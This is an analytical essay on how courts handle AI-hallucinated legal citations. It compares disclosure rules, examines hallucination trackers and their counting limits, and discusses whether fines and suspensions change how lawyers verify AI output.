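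A more practical complaint is that the rules are inconsistent. A lawyer with cases in three federal courts may have to certify whether AI was used for Wang in Denver, identify each AI-generated passage for Arteaga in Philadelphia, and promise the judges in Charlotte that AI was not involved. From January the same lawyer will need a different certificate to appeal from Wang's decisions. A mistake on one of these forms is a breach even if every citation is correct. Florida's single rule, which bans local additions, removes the problem within that state, but no one can impose a single rule on all American courts.

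Disclosure rules also depend on the filer knowing that AI was involved. Forey said that she might have read Google's AI summaries without realising it, and the immigration adviser Tahir Mohammed guessed that he had used Google's AI mode by accident. If either was telling the truth, they could have signed a false declaration in good faith. Both could have looked up the cases without knowing that AI was involved.

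Honest filers may also have reason not to disclose AI use, because a heading about AI on the first page can prompt the opponent to search for mistakes and the client to question the bill. The Canadian Federal Court's promise about adverse inferences was meant to reassure them, but it does not bind opponents or clients. Dishonest filers, who most need checking, can avoid this scrutiny by saying nothing, so disclosure draws attention to the people who obey the rule.

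As more lawyers use AI, disclosure also becomes less useful to the judge. Suppose a hundred lawyers each file a brief, and two of the briefs, both written with AI, cite invented cases. If ten lawyers used AI and all disclosed it, the judge could find both bad briefs by checking ten. If eighty used it and disclosed it, the judge would have to check eighty, which is hardly better than checking them all.

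For legal citations, verification is the better rule. Anyone with the right database can look up a case, so it does not matter who or what suggested it. A judge cannot check a witness's memory this way, and may have no way to tell that a chatbot has rewritten a statement unless someone says so. This is a good reason for New South Wales and the Civil Justice Council to treat witness statements more strictly than legal argument.

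### Signed and still false

A certificate cannot make the signer check the citations. LoDuca's signature on the *Mata* brief already certified it under Rule 11, as did the local lawyers' signatures in *Withers*.

More specific rules have failed as well. The Eastern District of Texas had told lawyers to review and verify computer-generated content before Brandon Monk filed a brief there in *Gauthier v. Goodyear* in 2024. He had used Claude, and the brief cited two cases that did not exist. The rule did not make him check the citations, but it gave the judge a clear standard to apply. The judge fined him $2,000 and ordered him to take a course on AI.

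An expert witness made a similar mistake in a declaration signed under penalty of perjury, a much more serious form of certificate. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, the state relied on a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. He had used GPT-4o to help draft it, and it cited two academic articles that did not exist. The judge accepted that he had not meant to mislead anyone, but excluded his evidence in January 2025.

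## Whether the penalties have changed how lawyers check AI output

The published figures can't be used to tell whether the penalties have made lawyers more careful, because they cover only lawyers who were caught. Brandon Monk, for example, filed invented cases in a court whose rules required him to check. A proper comparison would also need to count the lawyers who read the same rules, looked up every case and deleted the false ones.

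### What the two trackers count

Most of the figures come from a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started in April 2025. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), he was discussing the limits of language models in law when he realised there was little data on hallucinations. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details.

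*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions that he calls a judgment call. He does not try to track every false citation or every use of AI in court.

The database therefore misses false citations that nobody noticed, that lawyers withdrew before any ruling, or that judges ignored without comment. Its coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get, but is probably uneven even there. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that one system holds the federal courts' filings, while the vast majority of American cases are in state courts.

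Matthew Lee's UK tracker has looser criteria: it includes suspected and disputed AI errors and related false citations, so an entry is not proof that anyone used AI or misbehaved. Lee counts research entries, which are not always separate judgments. In February 2025 he knew of two or three British cases and expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now. He had 76 entries when he published *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) on 3 September. Eight weeks later he had 100.

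### Five a day, then fewer

Charlotin's database held about 120 cases in May 2025. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) recorded 149 on 8 June, and TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) recorded 1,545 a year later.

| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 3.8 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
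| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

These are additions to a list, and Charlotin often adds a decision long after a judge made it. Robert gives the 2026 cases by quarter: 462 in the first, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. That totals 1,390 and leaves 944 from earlier years. But the database had only 719 cases around the turn of the year, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), so Charlotin must have added roughly 225 of the older decisions, nearly a quarter of the 944, after that.

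The 2026 figures have probably grown in the same way. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that in May Charlotin described a plateau of 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. Both of the quarters he described now exceed that range. The third quarter would need only 86 late additions to match the first. The fourth quarter looks much lower, at about 2.2 cases a day compared with 4.1 in the third, but its data are also the least complete.

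Decisions also lag behind filings. Judge Aycock ordered the lawyers in *Withers* to explain their citations in December 2025 and penalised them in June 2026. The Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* that same week, as Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* notes. Many of the decisions from July to September 2026 must concern briefs filed before those rulings, so the third-quarter fall is poor evidence that suspensions and bans work. If they do, the effect should appear in decisions from late 2026 and 2027.

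Lee's figures have moved the other way. He added 24 entries in the 55 days to 28 October, or about three a week. But he added 13 of them in one batch, so the weekly rate depends partly on when he adds entries.

### What a steady count can mean

The number of recorded cases depends on four things, which a simple formula can separate:

C = N × h × (1 − v) × d

N is the number of filings drafted with AI. The share of those drafts that contain a false citation is h, and v is the share of the faulty drafts that someone corrects before filing. Of the faulty drafts that reach a court, d is the share that appears in a decision the trackers find. C is the number of recorded cases.

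Suppose that people draft 20,000 filings with AI, that 10% of the drafts contain a false citation, that lawyers correct half of those, and that a fifth of the rest lead to a recorded decision. The trackers would gain 20,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 200 cases. If AI use then doubled and nothing else changed, they would gain 400. If they still gained only 200, there are three simple explanations. The tools might have improved, so that only 5% of drafts contained a false citation. Lawyers might be correcting 75% of the faulty drafts instead of 50%. Or courts might be catching 10% of the uncorrected filings instead of 20%. Penalties are meant to raise the share of faulty drafts that lawyers correct, but nobody has measured that share.

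AI use has grown. Hicks cites a Law360 Pulse survey from the summer of 2026 in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms between academic years) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the number of cases with invented citations stays flat or falls while AI use rises, that suggests something has improved, unless courts are catching fewer of them.

Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. That is plausible, because an assistant connected to a case database can look up real cases instead of guessing. But the evidence on the models themselves is mixed. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the newest ChatGPT model invented citations more often than the best one from 2024. Charlotin also offers an AI citation checker with paid plans, so he has some commercial interest in a technical explanation, though he has been open about the product.

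Courts may also be catching a smaller share of AI errors because the errors have changed. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law. *Commit or Abstain?* found that 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. Such errors are harder to catch than invented cases. If chatbots invented fewer cases but misdescribed just as many, the recorded total would fall even without more checking by lawyers.

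### Lawyers and everyone else

Fines on law firms are unlikely to influence people who represent themselves, so only the lawyers' cases bear on whether professional penalties deter. According to an updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one tracker had listed 1,345 incidents by April 2026, involving 509 lawyers, 803 self-represented litigants and 16 judges. By mid-November, according to Hicks, more than 800 of the decisions in Charlotin's database involved lawyers.

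If both counts come from that database, it gained about 300 lawyers' cases in seven months, or roughly 40 a month. Lawyers have not stopped filing invented authorities. Their share of the total may have slipped from 38% in April to about 35% in November, but "more than 800" is too vague to confirm this. In Lee's tracker, lawyers account for only 18% of entries, and another 18% are mixed or unclear. He also groups lawyers who represent themselves with lay people.

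A fall in lawyers' share of the false citations would not show that they have learned faster than lay people, because the number of lay people in court is also rising. *The New Pro Se* (2026) analyses about 2.8 million American federal civil filings from 2008 to 2025 and finds that the proportion of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widely available to 16.94% afterwards.

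Quarterly figures for lawyers alone would be more useful than the combined ones. A researcher could produce them in an afternoon because the whole database is free to download, but delays in recording decisions would still affect the latest quarters.

### What a proper test would need

To measure deterrence, researchers would first need to know how many filings there were and how many involved AI. *The New Pro Se* shows one way to estimate how many involved AI. It used software to detect stylistic signs of AI drafting in complaints by self-represented plaintiffs. The detection threshold was based on complaints from before generative AI. After subtracting false alarms, it flagged 13.9% of the later complaints that were not written on standard forms. Lawyers' briefs would need their own threshold, because lawyers write differently.

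Next, someone would have to check a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had complained about them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes a similar audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. It found that references to nonexistent work rose sharply after language models became common, with what it calls a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction of them. If courts are no better than journals at catching invented citations, the 2,334 cases in Charlotin's database are a small part of the true number of cases.

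A similar audit of American court filings is feasible, at least for invented cases. Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, offers software that compares all the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection. CourtListener lacks about a tenth of real citations, so researchers would have to look up the unmatched ones in a commercial database.

Finally, the audit would have to compare the change in a court that introduced a rule or a heavy penalty with the change over the same period in a similar court that did neither. Suppose that the share of briefs containing an invented case fell from 2% to 1% in the year after one federal district introduced a rule, and from 2% to 1.4% over the same year in a neighbouring district without the rule. Something that affected both districts, such as better software, would explain 0.6 percentage points of the first district's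 fall, and the rule would explain only the other 0.4.

Such a study would have to be large, because false citations are still uncommon. Researchers would need about 2,300 briefs from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%, and more to compare two districts. The rules in the Northern District of Texas, Florida and the Tenth Circuit would all make good subjects.

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether penalties have changed how lawyers check AI output. The closest work is by Liu and colleagues, who collected more than 1,000 filings with invented citations, found the number growing each year and concluded that the problem was not yet correcting itself. They also call sanctions "reactive and unevenly applied". But their chart shows a cumulative total, which can never go down, and they do not compare it with the number of briefs that lawyers filed. Their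 data show that penalties have not eliminated invented citations, but cannot show how many there would have been without penalties.

### Who gets caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a 2025 analysis for Stanford, Riana Pfefferkorn looked at the lawyers behind the cases. She downloaded the American entries from Charlotin's database on 9 October 2025, kept those involving lawyers or paralegals, and removed two misclassified cases and a duplicate. That left 114 cases decided between June 2023 and October 2025. She then looked up the size of each firm. The firms total 129 because some cases involved more than one.

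| Size of practice | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5% |
| Government | 2 | 2% |

The plaintiff's lawyer was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. Only 34 cases named the AI tool, which was ChatGPT in 18, one of Westlaw's tools in six and Claude in five. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) also found that people who submitted hallucinations had most often used chatbots.

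These figures are not error rates, so they don't show that small firms are careless. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would account for many of the cases even if every firm made mistakes equally often. To compare the risks, she would have needed to know how many briefs each kind of firm filed. Large firms may also be better at spotting false citations by small opponents than small firms are at spotting theirs.

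Even so, a real difference is likely. A solo lawyer has no colleague to check the brief and may not be able to afford a research subscription. One lawyer interviewed by Cheong and colleagues took on public defence work without the support of an office and could not afford Westlaw. A larger fine does not make checking easier for a lawyer in that position.

Five lawyers appeared in Pfefferkorn's sample more than once. Four had two cases each, and William Panichi, whom an Illinois court fined $1,000, had four in 30 days. Panichi may have filed all four sets of papers before any judge penalised him, so his record is weak evidence of whether penalties work. The other 102 cases involved lawyers who appeared only once. That is mildly encouraging, but many of them had been caught only a few months before Pfefferkorn collected the data, so they had little time to repeat the mistake.

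Lawyers who repeat the error after a warning are better evidence that penalties can fail. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to repeat the error and then cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence", as one justice put it. Masnick (2026) reports on Techdirt that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. Steven Feldman in *Flycatcher* and Raja Rajan in Pennsylvania also repeated the error after judges had intervened. These lawyers knew about the risk and the penalty, so ignorance does not explain what they did.

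### What lawyers say went wrong

An article on the technology site Ars Technica, *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025), reviewed 23 cases in which judges had sanctioned lawyers over AI hallucinations. In many of them, the judges noted that admitting to using AI was the simplest way to avoid or reduce a penalty. Lawyers give their explanations to the judge who will decide their punishment, so they may claim ignorance or overwork partly to win leniency. Some of the explanations are still believable because they recur in very different cases.

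Lack of time is one of the most common reasons lawyers give for not checking AI output. Liu and colleagues cite lawyers in New York, Kansas and New Mexico who gave this explanation. Pfefferkorn, drawing on reporting by 404 Media, adds heavy caseloads, illness, caring for relatives and misplaced trust in colleagues. All of these problems existed before chatbots, but a lawyer short of time who might have filed a thin brief in 2015 can now produce one that looks thoroughly researched.

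Other lawyers think the software has already checked the citations. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes how outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that nonexistent authorities appeared in eight court filings. The lawyer who had used the AI said she believed the platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. She was wrong on both points. The threat of a larger fine might have done little to change her behavior, since she thought she had done what the courts require.

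Some lawyers come across AI without looking for it. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that Ravinder Dhillon, a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service, had cited an imaginary case to the English High Court. According to the extract in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution, the newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer in an internet search. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". This was 17 months after Dame Victoria Sharp's ruling in *Ayinde*, where Sarah Forey had suggested the same source for the invented cases she had cited.

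Training and policies do not always help either. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. In January the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had revised the brief with AI without verifying its citations, and filed a correction. He removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases.

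That lawyer led his firm's subcommittee on AI. According to Brinsa, the firm had an AI policy and had trained over 200 people. Few lawyers would have been better informed about the risk. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not penalize the firm. His correction suggests that he thought the problem was invented quotations and fixed only those.

### What experiments suggest

Experiments on non-lawyers suggest that warnings have a similar weakness. Scientific American describes one at Boston University, in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The students then used it for both kinds of task under a time limit. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to check them, but the warning about maths had no significant effect, partly because some students already trusted AI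 with numbers. Some also said the time limit had reduced their checking.

If lawyers respond in the same way, publicity about invented cases may teach them to confirm that a case exists but not to read it. That would fit the shift towards false quotations and misdescribed cases, although no one has tested this on lawyers. Penalties would then have changed lawyers' behaviour, but only by getting them to make the quickest check.

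In another experiment, at the Wharton business school, people received feedback on each answer and cash for getting it right. Both measures made them less likely to accept faulty AI advice, but neither stopped them altogether. A fine is a similar incentive, but it usually comes much later. Most lawyers who file an unchecked brief with no errors in it never get any feedback, and each time this happens, they have more reason to think checking is unnecessary.

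### Whether a fine makes checking worthwhile

Charlotin's database also gives some idea of how often lawyers who are caught have to pay. Of 50 consecutive entries from November 2025, 19 involve lawyers, and only three of those record an order to pay money. The largest, in a Colorado case against Eagle County, was a $3,000 fine and $25,000 in costs. Three more lawyers had received show-cause orders and might have to pay later. Another three got a warning or admonishment, and for five the database records no penalty. The rest faced other consequences, such as a referral, a public censure or, in Qatar, a finding of contempt.

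A rough calculation suggests that fines alone give lawyers little incentive to check citations. Liu and colleagues' results for GPT-5.1 would imply that a draft with 15 citations has a 64% chance of containing a false one. If courts notice one such brief in five, one in six of the lawyers they catch has to pay, and the fine is $5,000, the expected fine for filing the draft unchecked is 0.64 × 1/5 × 1/6 × $5,000, or about $107. Looking up 15 cases at five minutes each takes 75 minutes, which costs $375 for a lawyer who charges $300 an hour. Tripling the fine to $15,000, the amount in *Whiting* and *Scott*, raises the expected fine only to $320.

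The one-in-five detection rate is a guess, and the result depends on it. If courts caught two in five false citations, the expected cost of a $15,000 fine would be $640, and checking would pay for itself. Catching more false citations could therefore deter lawyers from skipping checks as much as raising fines would. Courts could run citation software on every brief, or check a random sample, and tell lawyers they do so.

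A suspension, the loss of a client or a permanent listing in a searchable database can harm a lawyer far more than a $15,000 fine. Insurers could add to the pressure by charging more to firms that do not verify citations. That would go further than the warning Lawyers Mutual gave its members in Graebe's *Courts Are Losing Patience with AI Hallucinations*.

Penalties are also uneven, and so harder to predict. In a bankruptcy case, a Seventh Circuit judge found "an astonishing number" of erroneous and hallucinated citations in one side's brief and wanted to sanction the lawyer. The majority only reminded the lawyer to take care, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. The Sixth Circuit was far harsher in *Whiting*.

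Claims that penalties have suddenly become severe may be overstated. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* reports that American courts imposed $5,000 in penalties in January 2026, $250 in February and far more in March. But the Fifth Circuit alone fined Heather Hersh $2,500 that February, so the tally is incomplete and exaggerates the jump.

*Reasonable or Overreach?* (Artigliere and Hamilton, 2025), by a retired judge and a law professor, stresses the difference between reckless misconduct and honest mistakes, and questions harsh sanctions where the citations did little harm. This distinction also matters for deterrence. The calculation above assumes that lawyers weigh the risk, but a lawyer who is certain that the cases are real sees no risk. Penalties can influence such a lawyer only indirectly, by making the danger of invented citations so well known that the lawyer is no longer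 certain.

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison hoped that news of *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that assumption naive. Pfefferkorn thinks that some lawyers never see the news stories, and suggests that every court might have to make every lawyer confirm that they understand the risk. Most lawyers must know by late 2026 that chatbots invent cases, but fewer may know that a paid tool, a search engine or a colleague's draft can contain the same errors.

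### The lawyers who never appear

Continued false citations do not prove that earlier penalties were too light, although judges often reason this way, as in *HoosierVac* and *Scott*. A judge sees only the lawyers whom earlier penalties failed to deter. If a fine in one case persuaded 99 lawyers out of 100 to start looking up their citations, the judge in the next case would still see the hundredth.

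There is good reason to think that many lawyers have become more careful. The United States alone has more than a million lawyers, while Charlotin's database has some 800 cases involving lawyers worldwide over three and a half years. Charlotin himself concluded that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". If most lawyers who use AI filed its output unread, the error rates Liu and colleagues measured would lead to far more false citations than courts have found, even if courts miss most of them.

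Good lawyers have always read the cases they cite, and they would do so even if *Mata* had never happened. The size of the database therefore cannot show how much of the checking is due to fear of punishment.

Interviews give a better idea of what cautious lawyers do. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Cheong and colleagues spoke to 17 people working in American public defence. Of these, 59% had never used AI professionally. One said the office had told staff to "stay away from it outside of Lexis or Westlaw". The interviewees wanted any AI research to be strictly checked by hand. Penalties may have contributed to this caution, but the interviewees also worried about cost, poor results and, above all, their clients' confidentiality. One called judges' disclosure orders "vague and unenforceable", and another complained that training on AI dwelt on the pitfalls and taught little about using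 the tools well.

Penalties probably influence firms more than individual lawyers. A managing partner who reads about *Johnson v. Dunn* can require a second lawyer to check every brief, which still applies when the person drafting is tired or overconfident. Only 11 of the 129 practices in Pfefferkorn's sample were firms with more than 25 lawyers, as one would expect if such procedures work. Other differences between large and small firms could also explain this, and the Delaware firm shows that a policy and training can still fail. A firm could test its own procedure by planting a false citation in a few drafts and seeing who catches it.

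In the year to July 2026 the SRA received 42 reports of AI misuse by the people it regulates, while Lee's tracker has only 18 entries for lawyers from all the years it covers. Not all the reports concern citations, but the gap suggests that some firms now find and report problems that never lead to a published judgment. More such reports would make the profession look worse in the statistics even if its lawyers were checking more.

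Usage data from citation checkers could eventually provide better evidence. Free Law Project's basic lookup is free, as is Charlotin's checker for up to three documents a month. If the operators published how many briefs lawyers upload before filing, and how that number changes after a well-publicised penalty, those figures would be the first direct measure of checking. So far, the operators have mostly described what the tools can do rather than how many lawyers use them.
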